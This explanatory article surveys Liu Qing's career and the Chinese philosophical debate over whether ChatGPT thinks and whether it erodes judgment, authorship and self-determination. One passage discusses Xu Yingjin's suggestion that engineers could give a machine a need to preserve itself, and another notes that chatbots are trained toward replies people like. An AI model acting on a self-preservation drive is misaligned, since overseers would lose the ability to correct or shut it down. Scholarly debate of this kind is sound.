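# Liu Qing's talks on ChatGPT and human agency

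## Who is Liu Qing, what talks has he given on ChatGPT, and how were they received?

Liu Qing (刘擎, born 1963) is a Chinese political philosopher and historian of ideas who teaches at East China Normal University in Shanghai. He writes a yearly survey of Western thought, lectures on modern philosophy inside and outside the university, and has been an instructor on a popular debate show. ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, raises questions close to his field: whether a machine that writes also thinks, and whether people who rely on it keep their human agency, meaning their capacity to form their own aims, judge for themselves and act accordingly.

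It is hard to establish whether Liu has answered those questions in public. Eight web searches and one news search found no lecture, interview or article by him on AI, and therefore no view counts, comments or press coverage. The queries paired his name with ChatGPT, 人工智能 (artificial intelligence), AI时代 (the AI era), the 2023 edition of his survey, and 主体性 (*zhutixing*, "subjectivity" or "agency", meaning being a subject who thinks and acts rather than an object acted upon). The search was thin because it omitted 大模型 ("large model", the usual Chinese shorthand for the technology) and DeepSeek, the Chinese model developer. It also did not cover The Paper, Dedao, Bilibili or Tencent News individually, and any of these could easily host a recording of a Shanghai professor. The staff page at East China Normal University lists no talk on AI, but its newest public lecture dates from January 2014,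 so it doesn't show whether he has given one since. Liu may well have spoken about ChatGPT, perhaps often, but a dated list of talks would require a recording or a transcript.

### From polymer chemistry to political philosophy

Liu studied chemical engineering before he turned to philosophy. The fullest account in English of how he got there is *Liu Qing Interview with Southern People Weekly*, a translation of an April 2020 magazine profile and interview by the journalist Li Zongtao, with an introduction by David Ownby. Liu grew up in Qinghai, in China's northwest, where his parents had gone from Shanghai in the 1950s to build a radio station. They planned to stay four years but stayed twenty. In 1978 he entered a textile institute in Shanghai to study polymer chemistry. He took two degrees in chemical engineering, in 1982 and 1985, and then taught in the institute's social science department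 until 1991.

He also wrote poems and film reviews and ran drama clubs. In 1986 he and the director Tao Jun turned Shakespeare's four great tragedies into one verse play. The cast wore burlap sacks on a stage of ten square metres, and Liu played himself, as a modern man. Two years later he attended a conference in Chengdu where Jin Guangtao, one of the leading intellectuals of the decade, was explaining his theory of modernization to a puzzled room. Liu says he stood up and explained in five minutes what Jin had failed to get across in half an hour or more, and that Jin sought him out at dinner, argued with him about Karl Popper, and invited him that night to do a doctorate. The story fits what his colleagues say of him. Xu Jilin, a historian at the same university and an old friend, thinks Liu is better as a performer than as a professor or scholar.

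Liu left for the United States instead. He earned a master's degree in political science from Marquette University in 1994 and a doctorate from the University of Minnesota in 2003. That year he joined East China Normal University as an associate professor of history. He moved to the political science department in 2013, chaired it from December 2013 to June 2020, and has been a Zijiang Distinguished Professor since October 2019.

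Much of his scholarly work introduces Western political thought to Chinese readers. He translated Charles Larmore's *The Morals of Modernity*, co-translated Charles Taylor's *A Secular Age*, and wrote books on modernity and on contemporary intellectual disputes in the West. A smaller part of his work concerns the media. He published two English-language studies of Chinese media and the public sphere with Barrett McCormick, in 2003 and 2011, and lectured in San Diego in 2008 on how commercialization was affecting public debate in China. From 2000 to 2006 he edited an intellectual website, Century China. He had therefore thought about how ideas spread through commercial media well before those media featured him.

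### The surveys and the lectures

At the end of every year since 2003, Liu has written a critical overview of that year's debates among Western thinkers. The philosopher Zhou Lian said this takes very wide reading, a grounding in theory, and an eye for which topics are representative or ahead of their time. Chen Jiaying, another philosopher, thought nobody else in China could do it. This praise comes from colleagues in a friendly magazine, and Ownby calls the profile a bit of a puff piece. ChatGPT would have been hard to leave out of the 2023 survey, so that is the obvious place to look for Liu's written views on it. But a survey reports other people's positions, and the views Liu relays in it aren't necessarily his own. It is also composed and revised, which makes it a different kind of evidence from an answer to a question on stage.

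His lectures are more personal. Li Zongtao began auditing Liu's graduate seminar on modern Western thought in 2016, a week after the suicide of Jiang Xulin, a political scientist in Liu's department who had once audited the same course. Liu told the students that one of his aims was to continue Jiang's unfinished reflection on how a person brought into the world without being asked can live with uncertainty and avoid living for nothing.

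In February 2020 he took similar material to Dedao, a Chinese platform for recorded courses that Ownby likens to TED Talks. The opening lecture was on being an awakened "modern person". Liu built the course around twentieth-century thinkers rather than classical texts. He chose them for their effect on public culture, and included some whose ideas the public holds without having heard their names. Taylor calls such ideas "social imaginaries", the background assumptions through which ordinary people make sense of their society. Liu named equality as one, meaning that modern people will not accept a legal or moral ranking of persons into high and low. He added individualism, by which he means that in some part of life the individual always decides and answers for the decision, and pluralism, the acceptance that other people may legitimately live by quite different beliefs. He used marriage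 as his test case, observing that arranged marriages are not necessarily worse than freely chosen ones, but that modern people reject them because they regard intimacy as a matter in which each person must choose.

The interview shows that Liu starts his lectures from a situation his listeners already live in and works back to the philosophers. It predates ChatGPT by two and a half years and doesn't mention AI.

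### A philosopher on a debate show

In 2020 Ownby could still call Liu "nobody's idea of an influencer", and found it odd that a popular weekly gave several pages to a mid-career professor. The debate show *Qipa Shuo* (奇葩说, known in English as *I Can I BB*) brought him a much larger audience. The encyclopedia article *I Can I BB* lists Liu as one of four instructors whom the host, Ma Dong, invited to the seventh season as experts in their own areas. The others were the Taiwanese writer and presenter Kevin Tsai, the stand-up comedian Li Dan, and the economist Xue Zhaofeng.

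The programme is a competition with questions drawn from daily life. In 2015, contestants argued over whether to buy a house and whether a highly educated woman wastes her education by becoming a housewife. According to RADII's *China's Hottest TV Show Right Now is Striving to Provide Space*, the show also gives a huge audience of Chinese millennials a forum for their worries. Nobody has published a figure for how many viewers went on to take Liu's courses or read his books, but far more people probably know him from the screen than from his work on Isaiah Berlin.

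Liu was in one respect an unlikely recruit for a televised contest. In the 2020 interview he recalled a distinction that he had learned at Marquette from his adviser James Rhodes and said he had never forgotten. A lawyer argues to win, and so gathers evidence that helps the case and hides or distorts the rest, while a Socratic debater examines all the evidence to find out what is true, and may change their mind. Liu gave the international student debating tournament as an example of the lawyer's manner. A televised contest presumably also encourages people to argue to win, so anyone quoting Liu from one should check whether he was giving his own view or helping a side make its case.

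### How ChatGPT works, and how it reached China

ChatGPT is an example of generative AI, software that produces new text, images or other content after training on large collections of existing material. It writes using a large language model, which takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, a word or part of a word. The program picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is finished. The Fudan University philosopher Xu Yingjin illustrates this for Chinese readers with a pair of conjunctions. After 不但 ("not only"), a model trained on a great deal of Chinese text gives a high probability to 而且 ("but also") further on, because the two regularly go together. The model picks up such patterns in pre-training, without anyone programming them as rules. Developers have it predict the next piece of an enormous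 number of texts and adjust its internal numbers whenever the prediction is off, so that the numbers come to reflect regularities of grammar, style and fact. After pre-training alone, a model will continue any text in any manner, which makes it a poor assistant. The developers therefore train it further on good answers that people have written (supervised fine-tuning). They then build a second model that scores answers the way human raters would, and use the scores to train the chatbot to give replies that people prefer.

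Zhao and Liu (2023), in *ChatGPT打响大模型热潮第一枪!人工智能大模型火爆全年的背后*, a review of the year for the Global Times, report that ChatGPT had more than 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch, which had no press conference and almost no publicity. OpenAI did not offer it in mainland China, though people found ways round the restriction. Nikkei Asia reported that regulators had told Tencent, Alibaba and other large companies not to give access to it, and Pekingnology's *Chinese views on ChatGPT and Baidu's upcoming alternative* repeats the report without confirming it. Discussion of ChatGPT still went viral in China, and many of the people who argued about it that winter had probably never used it and knew it from screenshots.

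The busiest weeks fell in February 2023. In a lecture at Sichuan University's library on 8 March, Hu Lin (2023) traced a rise in searches for ChatGPT from its release to a peak on 7 February. That day the search company Baidu announced its own chatbot, Wenxin Yiyan (Ernie Bot in English), and Microsoft launched its new Bing search engine, so Microsoft's launch may have contributed as much to the peak as Baidu's announcement. Alibaba confirmed on 8 February that it was testing a chatbot internally, and by the end of the month there were reports of a project team at Tencent. Later in February, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, told investors that the company would build Ernie Bot into its search engine and open it to the public in March.

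Officials were friendly but cautious about ChatGPT. When a Reuters journalist asked about it at a government press conference on 24 February, Chen Jiachang of the Ministry of Science and Technology replied that large language models had already acquired certain features of general AI. His minister, Wang Zhigang, said technology was a double-edged sword that needed ethical norms.

Some of the academics whom Pekingnology translated that month addressed questions a philosopher might have taken up. Yi Weidong, of the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, expected such programs to free people from routine learning and thinking for more creative work. Hu Yong, a media scholar at Peking University, was less enthusiastic. He said the programs were good at helping a writer, but people still did the heavy work of building a coherent narrative and checking its accuracy. The engineer Wu Hequan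 advised companies to apply AI in industry rather than follow foreign firms into chatbots. All three also spoke well of Baidu's prospects, as did a fourth academic, Yu Guoming, but this is not good evidence of a consensus because the article had set out to collect opinions on Baidu's plans.

Philosophers were slower to publish. Xu, writing after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, complained that most of the discussion concerned business value and users' impressions, and that specialists had said little. He wrote that reports of students cheating had led the public to think ChatGPT was useless for serious research, although Chinese scientists were already using it. He concluded that researchers need a broad understanding of their field to benefit from ChatGPT without being misled by its errors, and that Chinese science education does not teach this well.

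By May several of Liu's Fudan colleagues had contributed to a printed roundtable. In one contribution, *后人类纪文明的到来与 ChatGPT 的终极之问*, Wang Xingfu (2023) described opinion as split between those who treated GPT as a tool that empowers its users and those who pointed to its opacity, invented facts and inability to reflect or criticize. Wang asked whether people were gaining a power or walking into a trap in which they dethrone themselves. In another, *诸神之战* ("War of the Gods"), Wang Jinlin (2023) surveyed the foreign authorities whom Chinese readers were hearing from: Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia on AI's "iPhone moment", Henry Kissinger on an intellectual revolution, and Noam Chomsky on a machine that can describe and predict but cannot explain. Liu had sorted and weighed Western arguments of this kind for Chinese readers every winter for twenty years.

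### Reach, agreement and misquotation

If a video of Liu on ChatGPT does come to light, its view count and comments will be limited evidence of how the talk was received. A view count records roughly how often somebody started playing the video. One person can supply several views, and a viewer who left after half a minute counts the same as one who watched to the end, whether persuaded or annoyed. People who comment are a small and unusual part of the audience, and the top comments are the ones that other users liked or that the platform's ranking happened to favour. A comment with ten thousand likes is often a joke, and its likes show that it went down well with the people who saw it, not that most of the audience agreed.

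Excerpts need at least as much care. Liu's interview on the talk series 十三邀 ("Thirteen Invitations") circulates on the review site Douban as a viewer's notes, *十三邀-刘擎*. The viewer copied out some of Liu's sentences and added short reference entries on Berlin's two concepts of liberty, Jürgen Habermas's public sphere and Herbert Marcuse's *One-Dimensional Man*. In one of the copied sentences, Liu remarks that more and more of what shapes a person's fate is remote, impossible to understand and takes hold without that person's consent, so everyone feels some loss of control. The notes give no date for the interview and no sign that he had ChatGPT in mind. An editor who put those lines under a headline about AI would create a convincing but false quotation on the subject.

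In a similar case that February, an exchange circulated on Chinese social media in which ChatGPT allegedly approved of the United States shooting down a stray Chinese civilian balloon but disapproved of China doing the same to an American one. Zhou Ting, a dean at the Communication University of China, and the doctoral student Pu Cheng cited it in a forthcoming journal paper as evidence of a double standard. When Pekingnology's writer put the questions to ChatGPT, it did not advise shooting down either balloon. The original screenshot may have been genuine, since chatbots give different answers on different days, but the two scholars had based a charge of political bias on an exchange that a quick check could not reproduce.

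## Does Liu Qing hold that ChatGPT thinks?

There is no known record of Liu answering this question, in 2023 or later, so any account of his premises, or of a change of mind, would be guesswork. Other people voiced the public's worry. At the Fudan roundtable of May 2023, Wang Xingfu asked whether, if an AI had humanlike consciousness without the bodily limits on human memory and endurance, it would dethrone people and take their place. In July 2026 the People's Daily Overseas Edition ran the headline "When machines begin to think, how should humans live with them?" Wang's "if" posed a hypothetical, while the headline's "when" assumed that machines will think. But Wang was asking about consciousness and the newspaper about thinking, and a machine might have one without the other.

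### Four meanings of "thinking"

People who ask whether ChatGPT thinks may be asking any of four questions. The first is whether it can solve problems, which means getting from a question to a correct answer. The second is whether it understands what words refer to, so that it connects "red" to red things and not only to other words. The third is whether it has conscious experience, so that being ChatGPT feels like something. The fourth is whether it has purposes of its own, apart from what a user has just requested. Princeton University's *Can ChatGPT think?* (2024), the announcement of a lecture by the philosopher David Chalmers, similarly separates the questions of whether the program is intelligent, whether it understands what it says, and whether it is conscious.

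Something can have one of these abilities and lack another. A pocket calculator solves problems, but hardly anyone thinks it has feelings, and a newborn baby presumably feels hunger long before it knows any words.

Understanding is the hardest of the four to define. In 2024, after Geoffrey Hinton won the Nobel Prize in physics, the linguist Feng Zhiwei described Hinton's disagreement with Noam Chomsky. Hinton says that large language models understand, and that a network can learn the structure and meaning of language from enormous amounts of text by adjusting its weights. Chomsky calls what they do plagiarism, and holds that children learn language from very little speech because they are born with a mechanism for it. Feng concludes that machines and people learn language differently. He is probably right, but this doesn't show that only people understand it, because two learners can reach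 the same ability in different ways.

Some philosophers also include consciousness in the definition of understanding. Zhang Qingxiong, for example, says human understanding involves self-consciousness and rational reflection, and asks whether a machine without self-evident awareness of itself could begin to know things in Descartes's sense. On that definition, nobody can say whether ChatGPT understands without first determining whether it is conscious.

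### Brutus explains himself

A request that Xu made in early 2023 shows how little a single answer can establish. He asked ChatGPT what Brutus and Caesar would say to each other in a historical drama where Brutus had a private reason for the killing as well as a political one, because both men loved the same woman. ChatGPT had Brutus tell Caesar outright that he was killing him out of jealousy. Xu found this crude, because a statesman would be ashamed of such a motive and would avoid mentioning it.

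ChatGPT's answer only partly solved the problem. It included the murder and the rivalry that Xu had asked for but missed a condition he had not stated. Human scriptwriters make the same mistake often enough to have a name for it, "on the nose" dialogue. Xu describes only this one attempt, and he says that ChatGPT gave different answers to the same question at different times, so a second try might have gone better.

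The answer is nearly useless as evidence about understanding. Someone who understands jealousy can still write a clumsy line about it, and even a subtle line wouldn't have proved much, since the training text includes many novels and plays whose characters hide their motives. The answer shows nothing about experience, because the jealousy was Brutus's and a writer can portray jealousy without feeling it. It doesn't show whether the system has purposes of its own either, because Xu wanted the script, and a single request gives no chance to see what a system would pursue if left alone.

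Xu draws the much stronger conclusion that more training text could not fix the problem. He argues that statistics may show that ashamed people change the subject, but a listener has to model the speaker's mind to work out from a few words what this person is avoiding and why. In a companion paper on chatbots and self-deception, Xu concludes from tests with literary characters that ChatGPT copies routines of dialogue without insight into human psychology. These are claims about performance, so anyone can check them by giving a newer model the same scene.

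### Xu Yingjin's argument from the body

Xu's main argument would hold even if ChatGPT had produced a better Brutus. He takes it from Miki Kiyoshi (1897–1945), a Japanese philosopher of the Kyoto School, for whom imagination joins reason and language to feeling and desire. Xu finds four requirements for imagination in Miki: a body that perceives and forms images; emotion and will; practical contact with the material world, which corrects the images; and shared images that bind people together. Xu argues that ChatGPT meets none of these, and that its lack of a body explains most of the other failures.

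Xu explains the bodily requirement with Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, who grows up in a room without colours and learns the whole theory of colour from lessons. She can say which visible light has the longest wavelength, but she is astonished when she leaves the room and sees red. Xu says ChatGPT is in Mary's position because it has the sentence "stop at a red light" but no image of red to connect it with.

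The comparison with Mary works for experience but not for thinking in general. Mary lacks one kind of experience, but she still thinks while she is in the room. She reasons, answers questions and wonders what red looks like. So if ChatGPT is like Mary, it thinks, and if it doesn't think, the reason must be something other than a lack of colour experience. Xu's driving example has a similar weakness, because colour-blind people stop at traffic lights by noticing which lamp is lit.

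Xu considers two replies. The first is that enough text would already contain the products of human imagination, so a model could absorb them without forming images. He answers by imagining a novelist who writes the first story set on Venus. ChatGPT would have nothing to draw on, he says, while the novelist could pace the study and imagine walking on Venus by adjusting the feeling of weight on Earth. But the novelist would learn about the crushing pressure, the heat and the clouds of sulphuric acid from astronomy books, as a language model would. Even the size of the weight adjustment comes from a book. Xu has the writer subtract 16.3 per cent from Earth's gravity, when the correct figure is a little under 10, and pacing the study would not reveal the error.

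The other reply is to attach cameras or a robot body. Xu says this is too simple, because people connect sensation with language through schematic images. According to the theory of cognitive linguistics he follows, a speaker has to picture an object moving along a path into a container to use the verb "enter" properly. He complains that image-recognition systems skip this step and make mistakes no person would, such as taking a turtle for a submachine gun. But he sees no obstacle in principle to adding it. The psychologist Irving Biederman proposed that human vision assembles objects from at most 36 basic shapes, and Xu thinks a computer could do something similar.

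Despite these concessions, Liu denies that any future AI could have taste, pain, sexual love or the fear of death, since these depend on being alive. He says there will be no robot chef, because a machine that cannot taste cannot imagine a new dish and then check whether it is delicious. The conclusion that AI can never have human imagination *in the full sense* may well be true, but it is nearly true by definition. A person born without a sense of smell also lacks part of that imagination, and nobody doubts that such a person thinks.

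He says human will grows out of the need to stay alive and reproduce. But he allows that engineers could give a machine a need to preserve itself, along with a kind of alarm that concentrates its resources when it is in danger. Xu can't easily object that this purpose would be the engineers' and not the machine's own, because he counts the drives evolution gave us as ours even though nobody chose them.

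### Can a machine make anything new?

Xu also made the more testable claim that ChatGPT cannot go beyond its training text. Wang Meihua, a journalist at the People's Daily Overseas Edition, repeated a version of it in July 2026, writing that AI is good at summarizing and piecing together what is known but cannot create something from nothing.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, built years before ChatGPT, is a counterexample to Wang's version. In 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Commentators at first took its 37th move in the second game for a mistake, and *哲学 AI* ("Philosophical AI"; Sun, Jia and Zhang, 2026) describes the move as beyond human understanding. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo on human games and then let it play against itself, so it could discover strong moves that it would not have learned from the human games.

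Wang could reply that the move was already among the legal moves and AlphaGo only found it, but the same is true of every move a human master invents. If finding a strong, unexpected move doesn't count as creating something, then human Go players never create anything either.

Go is an easy case in one respect because, unlike a story set on Venus, every game has a winner and the program could learn from the result. But language models have advanced since Xu tested ChatGPT. Sun and colleagues rate OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 as close to human level in logical reasoning, and stronger models have come out since.

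None of this settles whether a machine has experiences. The same computation would have produced AlphaGo's 37th move whether or not AlphaGo felt anything, so the move isn't evidence either way. Nor does an inability to play Go show a lack of experience, since a mouse can't play but can presumably feel pain. Somebody who believes that consciousness consists in a certain organization of information might treat great ability as a hint that a system has that organization, but would still have to look for it inside the system.

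### Sun Xiangchen's case against drawing lines

Other philosophers think it is a mistake to search for what machines lack. Sun Xiangchen, a philosopher at Fudan, and his co-authors call this search an attempt at "ontological isolation", a permanent barrier between humans and AI as kinds of being. His co-authors are the president of Microsoft AI Asia and an intern there. Their company built the system that the paper describes, so they have an interest in its success.

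Sun and his co-authors compare the search for what separates people from AI with the old question of what separates people from animals. Animals change so slowly that a philosopher could name a difference and expect it to last, but AI changes from year to year, and philosophers have had to keep giving up the differences they proposed. Intuitive judgment was thought to be beyond AI until AlphaGo played Go at the highest level, and so was artistic creation until programs began producing pictures and songs. They see the habit of measuring every intelligence against human traits as defensive and human-centred.

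This is a fair criticism of anyone who predicts what a machine will never be able to do. But the barriers that fell all concerned performance. John Searle's Chinese room, which the paper mentions among the earlier arguments, concerns understanding. Searle imagines a man who follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters so well that people outside think he speaks Chinese, though he doesn't know what any character means. The man's performance is perfect from the start, so building a better chatbot can't refute Searle's argument. To refute it, one has to argue that the man, or the whole room, does understand.

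Sun and colleagues propose that philosophy and AI should shape each other instead of being kept apart by a barrier. Philosophers would supply ideas for designing models, and models would take part in philosophical work. Sun and colleagues say logicians have already supplied such ideas for step-by-step reasoning. To test the proposal, the Microsoft team built one AI agent from Sun's writings and another from those of a well-known American philosopher of gender, whom the paper doesn't name. The agents debated the individual and the family in a moderated format with opening positions, challenges and questions.

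Early versions of Sun's agent kept repeating themselves. The agent improved after the engineers adjusted the system on his advice and moved to a newer model. It introduced the phrase "a rooted freedom" from the web, which Sun had not used but thought fitted his theory. It also wrote a paragraph on his disagreement with the American philosopher that he was willing to accept as his own position, though he would have approached it differently. The paper says it is hard to tell whether such additions develop Sun's thought or are merely hallucinations, and suggests that a logically sound hallucination may still be useful.

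The paper concludes from this that the agent is more than a tool and resembles a friend, a second subject working beside the human one. The evidence is much too weak to support that conclusion. Sun judged his own agent, knowing which text it had written, and the paper reports no verdict from the other philosopher. A better test would have mixed the agent's paragraphs with unpublished ones by Sun and asked specialists to tell them apart. Even if the specialists had failed, the result would have shown only that the agent was skilled at developing a position, which is problem-solving. People chose the topic and the opponent, so the debate provides no evidence about whether the agent has purposes of its own.

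The paper itself sometimes draws a line between philosophers and chatbots. The co-authors say that philosophers need boldness and rigour in the same piece of work, and that a chatbot's temperature setting, T, can't provide both. If a model gives each possible next piece of text a score z, the program picks that piece with a probability proportional to exp(z/T). A low T favours the highest scores, and a high T gives unlikely pieces more of a chance. But a developer can generate many drafts at a high temperature and have the model check them at a low one. The co-authors also suggest that models can hold contradictory positions at once, like a quantum superposition. But the probabilities only concern which text comes next, so a program that gives "guilty" 60 per cent and "innocent" 40 per cent is not claiming that the defendant is both.

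Sun's practical proposal doesn't depend on any of this. Astronomers improved the telescope, and it transformed astronomy without anyone having to decide that it was a subject. Xu wants to class AI permanently as a tool. He argues that legal personality requires free will, which requires an ability to imagine the future, including what happens after one's death, but companies have legal personality without that ability.

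## Does he hold that generative AI weakens judgment, authorship and self-determination?

No remarks by Liu on whether generative AI weakens judgment, authorship or self-determination have come to light. In the 2020 magazine interview and *Thirteen Invitations*, he talked about how people judge, when an idea becomes one's own, and what can guide a person when tradition no longer supplies the answer. Those remarks don't mention AI. They suggest how he might approach the question, but his actual answer could well be different.

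### One essay

In an invented example, a student has to write an essay on whether her city should ban cars from its centre. She asks ChatGPT for one, and it produces an argument for a ban. She reads it through, cuts a paragraph on air quality because the figures look wrong to her, adds an example from her own street, tidies the style and submits the essay under her name.

The student weighed only one of the essay's reasons, when she cut the paragraph, and otherwise just checked that the essay read well. Whether the program weighed any of them depends on whether it thinks. Most of the thought in the essay came from people who argued about traffic in the texts OpenAI used to train the model. If the essay persuaded her, it also expresses what she now believes. The aim of passing the course was her own.

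Small changes to the story give different answers. If she had listed the arguments, made up her mind and used ChatGPT only to write out the result, the judgment and the thought would be hers, though the wording would not. Or she might have written every word by hand, for a law degree that her parents chose, without ever asking herself whether she wanted it. She would then be the author of a well-judged essay but still not be directing her own life. A teacher who bans chatbots might restore her authorship without helping her self-determination.

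### Judgment

According to the viewer's notes on Douban, Liu says in the *Thirteen Invitations* interview that judgment includes knowing that one's own standard is not completely accurate. He calls this awareness extremely important but says it takes a sense of proportion, because people can doubt themselves until they are unable to judge at all, or can become absolute and conceited.

A chatbot could upset that balance in either direction. A student may stop trusting herself if its prose sounds more assured than her own, or grow too sure of herself if she asks it only for arguments on her side. Liu's remarks in the interview Ownby translated are mostly relevant to overconfidence. He says that ideas nobody challenges never mature and that, like Isaiah Berlin, he doesn't much enjoy reading things he completely agrees with. He thinks academic debate in China is unsatisfying because people there,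 including parents, teachers, leaders and scholars, aren't in the habit of admitting mistakes. He recalls that his doctoral adviser in America was delighted when Liu pointed out something the adviser hadn't read.

Many students have no adviser like Liu's, but they can ask a chatbot to criticize their arguments at any hour. It will do so even though its developers trained it to give replies people like.

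In July 2026 Wang Meihua reported in the People's Daily Overseas Edition that more and more teachers see obvious traces of AI in homework and papers, and worry about their students' independent thinking. She compares taking over a ready-made conclusion to eating bread that someone else has chewed, which provides nourishment but builds no muscle. She accepts that the abacus, the calculator and the search engine freed people from mental drudgery, but thinks generative AI is different because it is the first tool to extend into creation and critical thought.

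The calculator is a harder case for her argument than she admits. It probably weakened mental arithmetic, but few people mind, since a rough estimate is enough to catch a mistyped sum. She therefore needs to explain why judgment is different from arithmetic. Tang Shiqi (2026), dean of international studies at Peking University, offers an explanation in his contribution to *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* ("Answering the Questions of the Age on AI Development"). Tang thinks AI has already overtaken people in logic but lacks *jianshi* (见识), the insight to grasp the root of a matter at once. People acquire it only through a great deal of study and hard thought, so they must keep doing the learning that machines seem to have made pointless. Tang calls this something of a trap. Researchers with enough insight might finish years of work in days, but only if they can keep up with the machine and tell its good results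 from its bad ones.

This explains the difference from arithmetic fairly well. Judging an essay takes much the same skill as writing one and can't be done with a quick estimate. But the argument assumes that people will still be better than machines at something worth checking. Tang leaves open whether insight will always be human. If it isn't, thinking for oneself will need a defence that doesn't depend on getting better results.

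Good marks would not show that a student who uses ChatGPT has kept her judgment. She can score well in maths without knowing how far to trust her own standards, which is the awareness Liu describes. A more direct test would be to give students a persuasive essay containing one bad argument, some months after they start using a chatbot, and count how many notice it. Marks do not measure self-determination either, since an obedient student with no aims of her own can do very well.

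Liu has sometimes taught with questions that have no answer key. During a typhoon in Shanghai in the summer of 2015, he gave a philosophy lesson at the Monsoon bookshop to children and parents who had come in from the storm. He read from a book of thought experiments by the British philosopher Julian Baggini. A bookshop employee said that nobody wanted the lesson to end and it ran longer than any other such event there.

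### Authorship

In 2007 Liu's student Ma Hualing handed in his first academic paper, a defence of Berlin against the criticisms of Leo Strauss and the Chinese scholar Liu Xiaofeng. Liu covered the draft in red ink. He called it "empty and specious" and compared its style to that of a very bad poet. He wrote that it looked convincing but developed no ideas, and that this would mislead both Ma and his readers.

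Ma's paper was entirely his own work, yet it drew a comment similar to those many teachers have written on essays from ChatGPT, so a text can be hollow even when its author is not in doubt. The remark about leading Ma astray also gives a reason to care who does the writing. Liu seems to have regarded writing a paper as a way to find out whether an idea holds up, and a student who has ChatGPT write the essay misses that.

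Liu told Ma to write something straightforward instead, which meant saying where the topic comes from, reviewing the literature, developing the analysis, and then giving arguments and proofs. That was good advice in 2007, but ChatGPT can now follow the same instructions well, so an essay with this structure no longer shows that a student has done the work. To find out, a teacher has to ask her about the essay, for instance why she cut the paragraph on air quality.

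In *Thirteen Invitations* Liu says that only experience can make a truth one's own. When people complain that they know many truths and still can't live well, he replies that those truths are not really theirs. By this standard, a student who reads ChatGPT's essay and agrees with it has not yet made its argument her own.

Almost nobody's opinions would meet Liu's standard. People take most of what they know from others, and someone who has never seen a war can have a considered view of one. Liu was talking about wisdom in living, where his standard is more plausible than it would be for traffic policy. His own yearly surveys consist largely of other people's thoughts. The Douban notes open with a remark, presumably Liu's about himself, that someone skilled at drawing tourist maps will find it hard to become one of the sights. Yet a map has an author, who chose what to put on it and is responsible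 for its mistakes. An edited ChatGPT essay could have an author in this sense too, if the student knew the subject well enough to defend what she kept.

Wang Wei and Liu Dachun (2024), in *ChatGPT的进化与人的主体性* ("The Evolution of ChatGPT and Human Subjectivity"), object to treating the program as a rival to human agency. They argue that ChatGPT owes much of its success to the collective intelligence of the people who interact with it, and that human *zhutixing* therefore plays an important part in the technology's development. This fairly corrects the idea that an alien mind writes the essay, but it doesn't support the student's claim to authorship. If the thought belongs to thousands of people, she is one more reader of it, and her teacher can't ask all of them to explain a false statistic.

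Journals have the same problem on a larger scale. Liu Jingxi (2025), a journal editor, writes in *數智時代* ("The Age of Digital Intelligence") that AI-written papers are the clearest sign of what is happening to scholarship. He wants editors to train themselves to use the technology rather than retreat from it, to respect digital ethics, and to keep the leading role so that human values govern the process. But an editor can keep the leading role and still publish a paper whose argument nobody has thought through. To prevent that, the editor would have to find a person who can answer questions about the argument, which is roughly what Liu Qing did with Ma.

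### Self-determination

When the magazine asked about his chief concerns, Liu asked what individuals can rely on to give their lives direction now that modern people no longer have self-evident universal standards, a problem he takes from Nietzsche and Max Weber. The interview appeared under the heading "There are too many answers, so how do you choose?" ChatGPT adds more answers and, if asked, will also choose among them.

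The Douban notes include the viewer's own entry on the two concepts of liberty that Berlin described in a 1958 lecture. The entry is not evidence that Liu used the distinction, but the distinction is useful here. Negative liberty is the area in which a person can act without interference from others. Positive liberty means that a person's life and choices depend on that person rather than on an outside force. A regulator who blocks access to ChatGPT reduces the public's negative liberty. A student who lets ChatGPT pick her career has lost no negative liberty, because nobody made her do it, but she may have given up some positive liberty.

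Berlin was wary of positive liberty because he feared that rulers would claim to know what people's "true" selves wanted and coerce them in the name of those selves. A university that banned chatbots to make its students freer would be doing a mild form of this. A better reason for a ban is that the university can't assess students by work they haven't done.

The notes also cover Berlin's pluralism, the view that some great goods are incompatible, so people have to choose between them and may suffer an irreparable loss. A chatbot can describe what someone would lose by choosing law over music, but it can't bear that loss for them. This is a better reason for people to make the choice themselves than any doubt about the quality of the chatbot's advice.

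Xu Yingjin has gone much further than Liu has on record. Xu, not Liu, denied that a future AI could ever have taste, pain or the fear of death. In his paper on chatbots and self-deception, Xu makes two existentialist criticisms of ChatGPT. The first is that it mechanically reproduces the opinions of what Martin Heidegger called *das Man*, the anonymous "they" of "they say". People who live by what "they" say hold views for which nobody in particular is responsible. The second is that it makes self-deception more common, in Jean-Paul Sartre's sense of hiding one's freedom from oneself. A man deceives himself in this way if he says that his job or his character left him no choice when he did have one.

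Heidegger's "they" fits the technology rather well, since a language model learns which words usually follow which. But a user who asks for an unpopular view will get a competent version of it. The worry applies better to people who accept the first answer, especially if thousands of students ask the same question and submit the same opinion. As for Sartre, "ChatGPT recommended it" is an excuse like those people have long made by citing their parents or horoscopes. ChatGPT makes the excuse easier to find because it can recommend something on any subject. Xu doesn't conclude that people should avoid ChatGPT. In his article on research, he suggests that language models may force Chinese universities to train scholars better.

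Tong Shijun, a philosopher and colleague of Liu's at East China Normal University, has addressed how much people may hand over to AI. At a forum during the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he distinguished between what people do, what they have and what they are. He said that AI may let people do and have almost anything, but that they could lose what they are. He also said that a life decision a person makes is completely different in kind from one a machine makes entirely in that person's place. Lü Qian (2026) reported his remarks for the business news outlet Yicai in *学者论道AI浪潮* ("Scholars Discuss the AI Wave"). In *人工智能时代，是人类尊严的挑战时刻，也是彰显时刻* ("The Age of AI Both Challenges and Displays Human Dignity"), Tong (2026) writes that AI may be a user's assistant, or at most the user's agent, but never the user's master.

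Most of the difficulty lies in the word "agent". An agent decides things on someone's behalf, and one that plans a holiday may make fifty small choices its owner never sees. Tong draws the contrast with a machine that decides *entirely* in a person's place, but usually a person glances at a suggestion and accepts it. One possible test of whether the person made the decision is whether they would have noticed a good reason to refuse. By that test, the student decided about the air-quality paragraph and probably about little else.

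Tong's defence of thinking is stronger than Tang's because it doesn't depend on people being better at it than machines. He says that dignity shows most clearly when someone could do wrong without punishment and refuses, and that people who could get every answer without thinking should likewise go on thinking. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the person who refuses does so because the act is wrong, and there is nothing wrong with letting a machine work out a train connection. Tong needs to say which decisions matter. Liu's course offers a start, with marriage as his example of a choice modern people insist on making for themselves.

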